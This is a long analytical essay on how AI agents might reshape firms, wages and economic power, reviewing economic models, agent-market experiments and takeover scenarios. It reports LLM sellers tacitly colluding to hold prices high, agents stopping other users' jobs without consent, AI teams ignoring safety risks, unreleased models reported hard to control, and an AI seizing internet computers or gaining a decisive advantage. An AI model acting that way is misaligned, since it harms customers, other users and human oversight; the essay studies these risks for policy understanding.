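The example economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coordinators are poor at both coding and writing but have a coordination of 0.97. Firms can run any number of AI copies at a cost of 1 each, and wages are in the same units. People refuse to work for less than 0.25. Firms can sell in a market that absorbs almost unlimited output or in a small one whose buyers want at most 200 units of output.

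| AI available | Best size of an AI firm | Coder's or writer's wage | Coordinator's wage | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Average human in competence and coordination | 7 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Superhuman competence, average coordination | 7 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Average competence, coordination of 1.6 | No limit | 0.41 | 0.25 | About 13 |
| Superhuman competence, coordination of 1.05 | No limit | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

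Even average AI lowers wages, because its output brings down the price of what people make. When AI becomes superhuman at tasks but not at coordination, coordinators earn more than coders and writers, since they can make teams of AI copies more productive. Coordinators lose this advantage once the AI coordinates better than they do. The coders and writers keep their jobs in every case, but in the last row they earn barely more than the least they will accept.

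People's jobs are much less secure if they can earn 1 elsewhere, the same as an AI copy costs. Imas and colleagues show two ways people can lose these jobs. In a firm that mixes people and AI, with AI coordination fixed at 0.96, the number of coders and writers falls gradually from about 4.6 to zero as the AI's task skill rises from 3 to 3.3. But if the skill stays at 4 and coordination improves, all 12 people keep working until AI coordination reaches about 0.85. AI-only firms then become cheaper than human-only firms, and all 12 lose their jobs at once. The best AI firm at that point has only 11 copies, so people can lose all their work while the market still has many small firms.

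Giant firms can also drive out the employers that keep wages up. In another example, a few small human firms survive beside the AI firms and pay their workers about 8 percent more than they could earn elsewhere. Once AI coordination exceeds one, these small firms can't match the giant firm's costs. In a very large market they disappear and their workers lose the 8 percent premium, even though the small firms had produced only a tiny fraction of total output.

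### One firm in a market or one owner of everything

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take the gain from joint direction as given and ask who should own the assets. Imas and colleagues work out how large the firm becomes but say little about ownership, since everyone in their model can rent the same AI at the same price. Neither model leads to one owner of the whole economy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms and more concentrated industries. Imas and colleagues find that a market ends up with a single firm only if the market is large, and nothing in their model would lead the dominant firm in one market to buy the dominant firm in another. Chatterji and colleagues also doubt that even very capable AI could plan for everyone, because allocating scarce resources among many agents with different wishes is an extremely hard computing problem.

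The single firm would probably also have more power in reality than it has in the model. Imas and colleagues assume that an outsider can always offer to replace the entire industry, and that the offer succeeds if nobody loses by it. The giant firm therefore earns only enough to cover its costs. A real challenger would have to raise enough money and rent enough computers to supply the whole market at once. If nobody could, the giant firm could charge more. Imas and colleagues expect regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent such a firm from forming.

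Competition among AI providers may be the most important of these. A thousand firms in a market could all rent their workers from one developer, which could raise their costs or cut them off. The developer's lead might also grow as its agents are used. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that AI agents produce training data as they work, and that a firm can copy any resulting improvement to all its agents. Neither formal model includes this feedback.

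Both models also leave out theft, though a headquarters could lose the knowledge of all 100 cafés in one break-in. They leave out war too, since they assume that nobody takes assets by force. Value drift would matter most near the threshold. If copies' aims diverged enough to lower their coordination from 1.01 to 0.99, the best firm size would be 174 workers instead of unlimited.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss antitrust law but don't include it in their equations. The cost formula from *Organizing Intelligence* gives a rough estimate of how much enforcing it would raise production costs. If a court split a giant firm into ten equal competitors, production would cost about 2 percent more with coordination at 1.01, and 58 percent more at 1.25. Governments could therefore keep many firms in the market with little increase in production costs at first, but would have to give up more output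 as AI systems got better at working together.

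## Experiments with markets of AI agents

How much a break-up would cost depends on how well AI systems work together. Researchers have begun to measure this directly by putting small groups of language models into simulated job markets, pricing contests and shared offices. The money in these experiments is imaginary, but the workers can actually be copied.

### A job market for AI agents

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a simulated gig platform called AI-Work. In each round the platform posts jobs with budgets, and every agent either bids for some of them or gives up a round's income to train. Nobody can see an agent's true skill, but everyone can see its reputation, which depends mainly on how well it did earlier jobs. The platform ranks bids by

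score = reputation^0.6 × (budget / price)^0.4,

with some random noise to represent clients' tastes. Leaving out the noise, an agent that halves its price raises its score by 32 percent, enough to beat a rival whose reputation is up to 59 percent higher.

Eight language models competed with one another and with two simple fixed strategies for 100 rounds, in ten runs. GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share of the work, 15.0 percent, with winning bids that averaged 55 percent of the budget. GPT-5 came second with 14.2 percent, and its winning bids averaged 74 percent of the budget. Llama 4 Maverick won only 3.7 percent, less than either fixed strategy. These shares measure skill at bidding and training rather than at the jobs, because the main experiments drew the quality of finished work from a simulated skill score.

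Even copies of one model performed differently when given different instructions. In 25 further markets where every language-model agent ran on GPT-5, those told to think about their own standing, their rivals and later rounds had a market share of 14.3 percent, compared with 9.7 percent for those told only to reason step by step.

When the platform published the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut one another. Across several versions of the market, winning bids late in the run averaged 61 percent of the budget, compared with 71 percent when prices stayed secret. This fits Hanson's expectation that competition among copyable workers drives pay down, but it can't show where pay would stop falling, because AI-Work leaves out the cost of computing and its agents therefore have no subsistence wage.

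Chiu and colleagues studied concentration in a market of 100 agents that acted at random. Agents with the best reputations won a disproportionate number of jobs because they could do many at once. With only one type of job, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one agent has everything, was 0.70. With 64 types, each with its own reputation score, it fell to 0.24. Having many job types would limit concentration less if clients considered a clan's reputation in one trade when hiring it for another, as they probably would.

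Chiu and colleagues warn that one replicable agent with a massive lead in reputation could monopolise a market, because clients would stop trying the others, which could then never build a reputation. The researchers suggest that platforms give less established agents a better chance of being matched with jobs. The runs with language models could not have produced such a monopoly, because each agent could take at most three of the 16 jobs in a round, or 19 percent. The leading model reached four-fifths of that limit.

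### Agents that pay one another

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets up a market among agents working on the same task, an idea that the computer scientist Eric Baum tried in the 1990s with hand-written rules. The agents all run on one language model but have different instructions and, in some tasks, different tools. At each step, the right to act goes to the highest bidder among the agents that consider themselves suited to the situation. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward from the task.

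Suppose a planner bids 2, a calculator 3 and a checker 4, and a correct answer pays 10. The planner pays 2 to the house and receives 3 from the calculator, gaining 1. The calculator pays 3 and receives 4 from the checker, also gaining 1. The checker pays 4 and receives 10, gaining 6. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 4, so it can't survive for long if it keeps buying bad calculations. Useful early steps therefore earn money without anyone having to judge them.

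Every agent pays rent between tasks. The system deletes agents that run out of money and replaces them with revised versions. It also makes slightly altered copies of the richest agents. It sets each new agent's bid just above its competitors' bids, so that every new agent gets at least one trial.

On a set of competition mathematics problems, a market of deliberately restricted agents averaged 43.9 percent correct across runs, worse than the 51.9 percent that the same model scored working alone without restrictions. In the best run, the market improved from 15.9 percent to 57.0 percent. The market did better on financial research, where it averaged 52.5 percent against 45.0 percent for a single agent. Removing the auction lowered that average to 48.0 percent, and not replacing bankrupt agents lowered it to 26.0 percent, so replacement mattered much more than bidding.

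Qi and colleagues also tested whether a generalist with every tool would take over the financial research market. Its descendants multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then dwindled to one agent, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight members each. This is some evidence against a natural monopoly of generalists. But the specialists were the same model with different instructions, and the system's operator set the rent and received the answers. The experiment therefore resembles the competing departments that Patel imagined inside an automated firm more than an economy with many owners.

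### Price-fixing without an agreement

Hanson's forecast of low wages assumes that rival clans don't form a cartel, but copies of a language model can keep prices high without one. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents based on the open-source model DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly set prices as rival sellers. Two copies told to maximise long-run profit settled on prices 22 percent above the competitive level, and in their written reasoning they stressed the need to avoid a price war.

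| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient copies | 22% |
| Three patient copies | 36% |
| Four patient copies | 11% |
| Five patient copies | 3% |
| One patient copy and one short-sighted copy | 10% |
| One copy with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient copy and a simple learning algorithm | 2–8% |

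These results suggest that five sellers, or two that differ in patience or information, might be enough to protect customers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports less reassuring results. Every market had four sellers, and Lee used the cheapest models from four developers. Each product cost 1 to make. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that maximised the sellers' joint profit was 2.05. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. The agents couldn't communicate, and their instructions didn't mention coordination.

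Over 20 runs of 200 periods, four copies of Claude captured 79 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over competitive sellers. Four copies of Gemini captured 72 percent, four of DeepSeek 24 percent, and four of GPT none, because GPT's prices drifted so high that it lost too many customers. Markets that mixed models were on average no less collusive than markets with one model. Only the market with one seller from each developer was significantly less collusive than the single-model average. Gemini did the most to keep prices high in mixed markets, but Claude and DeepSeek earned more by charging a few cents less.

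Prices stayed high in Lee's markets and fell in AI-Work, even though the sellers in both were language models told to make money. The number of sellers is a likely reason. A seller with three rivals can see a price cut and respond to it, while an agent bidding against nine others for a job mostly learns what price it must undercut. If three or four clans supplied each trade, as *The Age of Em* makes plausible, Lee's markets would be the better guide, and wages could stay well above hardware cost even if the clans never communicated.

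Agents may also cooperate because they believe they are alike. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Telling models how similarly they and the other player make decisions could induce them to cooperate, though models differed drastically in how they responded. The set of questions used to calculate the similarity score made little difference. When models judged similarity themselves by reading another model's reasoning, they systematically rated it as high. Perceived similarity is a much weaker reason to cooperate than the loyalty in Shulman's superorganisms, but it might also apply to agents that aren't copies.

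### Shared blind spots

Acting alike helps sellers keep prices up, but it hurts agents that need to spread out. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a route-choice experiment in which agents running on the same model all responded to a shared warning about other drivers by avoiding the same road, which left it underused. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes per journey, but no agent did. Groups that mixed people and agents had lower total costs than groups of agents alone.

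Copies can sometimes avoid this with a simple change. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose option A, chose option B, or waited. A group could complete all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. Identical agents with identical information tend to make the same choice, so the experimenters gave each agent in a group a different random number. Requests for A hardly changed, at 158 of 216 compared with 160, but nine of the 24 groups now split well enough to complete all eight jobs. Hanson had objected that copies with the same values might waste time on the same task, and giving each copy a different number would remove some of that waste.

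It would not correct a mistaken belief that all the copies share, and hiring agents from several developers may not correct it either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known answers. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they always moved together. Overlapping training data and similar methods of training on human feedback are possible causes. If forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two is ρ, averaging n of them leaves this fraction of the variance of a single forecaster's error:

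ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging three forecasts removes only 13 percent of the error variance, compared with 67 percent if the errors were independent. Averaging a million would remove only 20 percent. A decision market of AI analysts from every major developer might therefore be little more accurate than one analyst.

The correlation probably overstates how much the models have in common. Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any measure of excessive agreement depends on the choice of models and questions, and on how much agreement one would expect from independent minds. An event that surprised everybody would also produce correlated errors among human forecasters.

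### Teams of copies and teams of strangers

Patel and Dai expected copies with common aims to avoid most of the waste in large organisations. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested something close to this by comparing one agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one as manager and eight as programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average.

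With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 1 and 5 points for the two weakest models. In a second task, keeping misinformation out of news recommendations, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's ability therefore did not predict how well its copies would work together.

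The team members shared a goal, but each tended to look after only its own part of the program. They tested the finished program less often, and when they noticed a danger they were more likely to ignore it or leave it to someone else. Whether any agent tested the program, whether any noticed harm and whether any tried to fix it together statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap in the sepsis task. Mutual review and group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one copy in charge of safety and have the manager write a safety specification. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of 12 tasks, found that teams served business goals better than individual agents but were less aligned with their developers' standards.

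Dividing the work was enough to change how the copies behaved. Value drift can't explain the change, because the copies had hardly any time to diverge. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, but their result counts against Patel's claim that a firm run by copies of one manager would have no principal-agent problem.

In an economy with many owners, agents would also have to deal with agents that serve someone else. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this in 77 scenarios with up to five models. It compared a single agent serving all the users, called a coordinator, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. In the hardest setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, coordinators achieved 64 percent of the best possible value, and teams that could exchange messages achieved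 30 percent. With Claude Sonnet 5, coordinators achieved 32 percent and these teams 12 percent.

As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. That would suit someone who owned all the jobs, but a researcher whose job was stopped would want property rights.

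Separate agents did much better once they had common rules. In another setting, four programmers' agents competed to get their fixes into a software release before a deadline. Opus 5 teams achieved 81 percent of the best possible value, and the coordinator achieved 92 percent. When the agents knew the release manager's order of priority, they reached about 97 percent, even without a leader. At a simulated clinic, clearer booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3 percent. In the budget setting, teams of four or eight also beat the coordinator if an extra agent told them to rank jobs by value.

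The coordinator's advantage came largely from having one set of priorities. Separate owners could also agree on one, or accept one from an outside authority. The experiment did not test whether prices could produce the same advantage, because the agents had no money to buy a larger share of the budget. An auction might have revealed which jobs mattered most, but the richest researcher could have outbid the one with the most urgent work.

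### The case for many specialised agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that economics favours many agents over one general system. Krier, who defended markets against Patel's central mind, is a co-author. The most advanced model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough. For a financial report, one agent might search for company filings, another extract the figures, and a third analyse them, while a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. Tomašev and colleagues think human-level AI may first appear as such a network, in which no single agent has all the necessary skills.

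Suppose a general agent charges $10 for a task and always succeeds, while a specialist charges $1 and succeeds 90 percent of the time. Trying the specialist first and passing its failures to the general agent costs an average of $1 + 0.1 × $10 = $2 per task, instead of $10. The saving disappears if checking the specialist's work costs $8 or more per task. The general agent still handles a tenth of the tasks and earns half of the revenue, so its owner may remain the largest business in the market.

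*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by many of the same researchers, adds an argument from dispersed knowledge. Agents will work for different people and organisations, and perhaps none will have information about the whole system. Suppose two assistants are trying to book the same hotel room, and each has information about its own user's other preferences. One can give up the room for a payment and spend the money on something its user values more, without either assistant having to tell a central planner everything about its user.

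Dispersed knowledge did cause problems in *Worse Together*, but a single coordinator handled it better than a team of separate agents. When users shared a food order or a booking, one of them made a special request. In 94 to 99 percent of completed team runs, someone sent this request to the agent that placed the order, but in only 47 to 67 percent did that agent have it in view when placing the order. The coordinator heard every user directly and honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. The argument for separate agents is therefore strongest when users won't confide in a shared agent, or when their combined knowledge is too much for a single agent to take in.

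Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, make a different case, based on how groups solve hard problems. People with different methods search more widely and keep pursuing unpopular ideas for longer. Most researchers once attributed stomach ulcers to excess acid, but a few dissenters kept working on the bacterial explanation, which proved correct. The results on routes and forecasts support Singer and Garzino Demo's worry about uniform groups. But a single owner who accepted the argument could run a varied team.

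### Many agents, few owners

All these arguments for having many agents could hold even if the agents had few owners. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents may coordinate better if they are copies of one base model, which gives buyers a reason to choose the same developer. A developer that rents agents to many firms could change how all those agents behave with a single update, even if the market appears to have many competitors.

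*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes tying every agent's digital identity to a verified legal owner, including agents that other agents create, and taxing excessive accumulations of computing power. A register of owners would expose a company that posed as a hundred independent traders. It would not detect the problem in Lee's experiment, where four separate owners using the same model could earn most of a monopoly's extra profit, unless it also recorded which model each agent runs on.

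The agents in these experiments also own nothing and don't live on their wages. An agent that loses every bid in AI-Work can still bid in the next round. In *Economy of Minds* a bankrupt agent disappears, but wealth is only a score, and the designers' program decides which agents to copy. Hanson expected selection to favour lineages that invest well and accept low pay. Such selection would require workers or their owners to spend earnings on more copies.

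If some agents are more capable than others, their owners' wealth could become more unequal. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites preliminary evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and a small advantage could add up over thousands of deals a day. None of the experiments let winning owners use their profits to buy more computers, better models or a rival.

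## When a lead becomes control of the whole economy

Owners who could reinvest their profits would get ahead of their rivals, but a lead alone doesn't give anyone control of an economy. If all businesses grow at the same rate, their relative sizes don't change. An owner can take over through growth only if their business keeps growing faster than everyone else's.

### Head starts and faster growth

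Suppose two emulation cities follow the same path, but one starts three months earlier. Its size relative to the other is

size ratio = 2^(head start / doubling time).

If output doubles every month, as Hanson expects in *The Age of Em*, a city with a three-month head start is eight times as large as its rival. With the 18-month doublings of his 2001 model, it is only 12 percent larger. Either ratio lasts as long as both cities grow at the same rate. The leader's share of total output also depends on the number of rivals. A city eight times as large as its only rival has 89 percent of the total, but one eight times as large as each of ten rivals has 44 percent.

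A difference in growth rates matters much more, because it compounds. Suppose a bloc with 10 percent of world output doubles every month, while the rest of the world doubles every two months. After a year the bloc has grown 4,096-fold and the rest 64-fold, so the bloc's share is

(0.10 × 4,096) / (0.10 × 4,096 + 0.90 × 64) = 88 percent.

The bloc passes half of the world economy after a little over six months and 99 percent after about 20 months. But rivals can delay this for a long time without fully matching the leader's growth. If the rest of the world doubled every 33 days, the bloc would have only 19 percent after a year and would need nearly three years to pass half, which is longer than Hanson expects the whole emulation era to last.

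One reason a leader might grow faster comes from Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If an economy can turn its output into more workers, its growth may speed up as it gets larger. The essay illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. A country with twice the output grows twice as fast. If the larger of two such countries starts out growing at 10 percent a year and the smaller at 5, the larger produces three times as much as the smaller after five years and 11 times as much after nine. The equation gives infinite output after ten years, so it can hold only for a while. Under the steady growth of Hanson's main 2001 model, by contrast, a lead doesn't widen by itself.

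### What would let rivals keep up

Trade makes it harder for the largest country to pull away. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and grow faster than an isolated America. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. The United States and its allies already have that much together. America might also get there alone. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and the essay estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. (A quarter can't literally rise eightfold, but the figure is about right if American output grows eightfold relative to everyone else's.)

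Rivals also depend on the same suppliers. No country can make advanced chips alone, and an America that cut itself off would have to rediscover what the Dutch machine maker ASML knows. In one of Forethought's examples, a sudden break in trade cuts every country's output to a third. Recovery would take 37 years at today's growth of about 3 percent a year, but only seven weeks if output doubled every month. A leader in the faster economy might therefore accept the loss, or threaten a break to get better terms, so dependence on suppliers would restrain it less. This dependence is also uneven. Research reported by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* shows that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply.

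Forethought's most serious doubt about its own argument is that followers can copy what the leader had to discover. If they always reach the leader's level three months later, they never catch up, but the leader is never more than eight times ahead, which is the ratio a three-month head start gives. To stop them, a government would have to prevent its own companies from selling AI services and machines abroad, and smugglers would still get some through. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that about $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia.

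Even if the United States led in AI, new factories might be built in other countries, where most of the world's workers and machines are. American AI systems might direct German workers in German factories to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. This would spread the technology but not necessarily the profits, just as European empires owned many of the mines and railways they built on other continents. The German firms might keep most of the gains if several American companies competed for their business.

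A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, expects much less imitation. He argues that once AI systems hold all the important secrets, there will be no human employees to leak them and no way to place a human spy. He thinks even a small nation could outgrow the world if it began AI's rapid self-improvement years ahead, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a severe trade embargo. Such secrecy is plausible for methods that never leave a data centre, but less so for robots, because a buyer can take one apart.

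Cross-border investment would spread the income from growth even if production became concentrated. If outsiders own 40 percent of the fast-growing bloc in the earlier example, its members hold about 53 percent of the world's wealth after a year instead of 88 percent. But this protects outsiders only if the bloc's courts continue to honour their shares.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on a single project

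In 2008 Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether one project could do all this without a country behind it. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to make "a fast, local increase in capability", as quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours. He thought the AI would end up far smarter than anything else and could soon produce inventions that would take people decades.

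Hanson answered with an imaginary company, UberTool, in an exchange later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). UberTool makes tools for improving its own tools, and keeps the main improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help a team build better and better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the first computer mouse they had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that the team would have done much better even if it could have traveled through time to see modern software, because good tools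 also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because too little of what his team produced improved its ability to produce more. A mouse saves a programmer time but doesn't change her brain, whereas an AI could improve the system that does the improving. This is the mechanism in Forethought's equation, applied to one project instead of a country. Yudkowsky also pointed out that many people can share a good design, but an AI that took over poorly defended computers on the internet could then keep other AIs out of them.

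Yudkowsky and Hanson compared the possible jump with different events. Yudkowsky thought farming was too small a change and had in mind something more like the first human brains. Hanson accepted that one form of early life seems to have eliminated every other. But he thought farming and industry had spread more evenly because information leaked more easily, partly through shared standards, and he expected this to continue.

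Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap tends to be larger if winning once makes it easier to win again, if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if whoever first seizes a resource can easily defend it. It tends to be smaller if competitors buy from one another, can see one another's methods, or can each adapt to a different niche. Antitrust law can also limit the gap. Competitors that own large shares in each other care less about who wins, so they tolerate bigger gaps but also share more information. People can observe most of these conditions before any takeover, which makes the disagreement easier to test.

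### Leads among AI developers

In late 2026 no AI developer has a large public lead. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, and that neither they nor four other models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. The previous leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had each scored 65 percent on similar work tasks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

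The leaders also have different strengths. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 at 164, but Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields and also found it weak at software engineering. Hanson thought separate niches like these were one of the conditions that would let several competitors survive. Competition also affects prices. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* that Anthropic priced its November models 20 percent below GPT-6 Astra.

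Other developers are not far behind. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Google's best model tied Fable 5.1 in October, and the best model with downloadable weights matched the cybersecurity performance of the leading closed models from six or seven months earlier. A six-month lag makes little difference to relative wealth while the world economy grows by 3 percent a year. But if output doubled every month, an owner six months behind would have a sixty-fourth of the leader's output.

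These comparisons cover only released models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The gap between the two companies could therefore be much wider than the gap between their public models. In debates inside the companies, some people want to keep future frontier models internal and give outsiders only the resulting products. That would resemble UberTool's plan and give rivals fewer chances to copy. At present, though, at least two companies have powerful unreleased models. The sources also said that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and a developer gains little advantage from a model it can't control.

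### From an AI monopoly to half the world's capital

Forethought considers it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that one company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its own research before anyone else, then buying most of the world's AI chips because it could use them more productively. For some months or years it would supply nearly all the world's mental work, adjusted for quality.

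It would then have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before a rival caught up. The world's stock of productive capital is worth about $400 trillion, far too much to buy. But if the company started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month for nine months, it would have

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion.

With one doubling a year, which is closer to Forethought's estimate for the period just after human-level AI, the company would have only $1.7 trillion. The calculation also assumes that everyone else's capital doesn't grow. If their capital doubled once, the company would still be behind.

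The essay later raised its estimate of the chance somewhat, because the AI directing the factories might by then have improved itself well beyond human level. A company would also find it easier than a country to turn down trades that helped its rivals. But the company would have to keep its government from intervening while it built an industrial base that could supply an army.

A government might want the lead for its own country. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), which takes its title from a history of how Europe's economy pulled ahead of China's, reviews the administration's efforts to keep America ahead in AI. But a country can try to lead without trying to shut everyone else out. Forethought thinks a deliberate attempt to outgrow other democracies would conflict with many American values. It thinks such an attempt is more likely if a small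 group seizes power, or if an alliance extends today's chip export controls to keep authoritarian states behind.

### A decisive advantage, now or later

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a lead a *decisive strategic advantage* if it is large enough for "complete world domination". Whoever has one could form a singleton, but might decline or wait too long. Outgrowing the world is an unusual way to get such an advantage, because it requires no attack on anyone.

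An advantage based on better technology may also be temporary, because others can catch up when the leader runs out of things to invent. Forethought suggests that a leader could make its position permanent by taking resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that produced 90 percent of world output and claimed 90 percent of the solar system would still be far ahead after everyone had the same technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could also take nearly everything, since other countries would have good reason to stop it.

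Bostrom thinks a singleton could still form later if no one wins at first. For example, a second technological transition could be large enough to give one of the existing powers a decisive advantage. That transition might be the arrival of cheaper AI or redesigned minds, which would end Hanson's emulation era. If it made growth sixty times faster again, output would double every half-day, and a one-week head start would amount to 14 doublings, or a lead of about 16,000 to one.

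Repeated transitions make a singleton more likely if singletons last and multipolar worlds don't. If each transition had an independent 20 percent chance of producing a permanent singleton, the chance of getting one within five transitions would be 67 percent. That figure would be too high if the owners learned from each transition how to prevent a takeover in the next, or if singletons sometimes broke up.

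Bostrom's other late route is a treaty between rival powers, perhaps enforced by copied inspectors of the kind Shulman proposed. Unequal growth makes the terms hard to settle. A bloc that has 10 percent of output today but expects 88 percent in a year won't accept a tenth of the votes, and the others have little reason to offer it a majority. Agreement should be easier before anyone knows who will grow fastest. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes agreements to share power among the measures that are feasible only if people work on them early.

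### Would the strongest respect property?

An owner who had outgrown everyone else could seize whatever the others still owned. In 1994 Hanson expected emulations to leave human property alone for the same reason that short people don't rise up against tall ones, but this reason applies to groups that live and work together. He acknowledged that violence is more common between groups that live apart, as in wars between neighbouring nations, revolts by ethnic minorities against governments run by others, and slave rebellions. He therefore advised against banishing emulations to space or the seas.

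In *The Age of Em*, humans and emulations would hardly live together. Emulations would have their own cities and think about a thousand times faster than humans, so a human's three-second pause in conversation would feel like 50 minutes to a typical emulation. Few emulations would have a human among their best friends.

Hanson's examples also involve humans, whose powers are roughly equal. Short people who attacked tall people would meet an enemy about as strong as themselves, and the survivors might then turn on one another. Forethought describes an economic version of this risk. If 100 owners have equal wealth, 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. But 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25, so the original 51 might prefer not to start. The risk of a later split restrains only groups that could split. A government can stop its regions from breaking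 away, and a common ideology or enforceable promises may hold an alliance together. A clan whose members shared the same aims would have less reason to fear a split than a government or an alliance would.

In the reading group's *Superintelligence 18*, one participant proposed giving every family of copies a vote, a basic income and protected autonomy, regardless of its size. Another replied that less efficient families would have to defend their wealth against more efficient ones, which might use armies, hacking, persuasion or politics to take it. The first participant had assumed that an authority with a monopoly of power would prevent such crimes. The second pointed out that this assumption leads back to a singleton.

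Without such an authority, the safety of property depends on how attack compares with defence. Hanson noted that cheap emulated soldiers tell us little about this, or about whether armies can grow faster than economies. Suppose an attacker needs r dollars of military spending to overcome each dollar spent by the defenders, and everyone spends the same fraction of output on arms. The leader can then conquer the rest when

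leader's output / everyone else's output > r.

The table applies this to the bloc that starts with 10 percent of output and doubles every month while the rest takes two.

| Attack spending needed per dollar of defence | Share of output needed to conquer the rest | When the bloc reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | 6 months |
| $3 | 75% | 9½ months |
| $10 | 91% | 13 months |
| $100 | 99% | 20 months |

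Strong defences can protect a rival permanently if the leader's advantage stays fixed. A city eight times as large as its only rival could conquer it if r were 3, but never if r were 10. Strong defences only delay conquest by a bloc that keeps growing faster than its rival.

The slower countries also have to decide whether to attack, since they can see the bloc growing and are much stronger at first. If r is 3, they could conquer the bloc during roughly the first three months. After that, neither side could conquer the other until the bloc reached three-quarters of world output. But if attack were so easy that r was one half, either side could win by striking first for about four months, from the fifth to the eighth.
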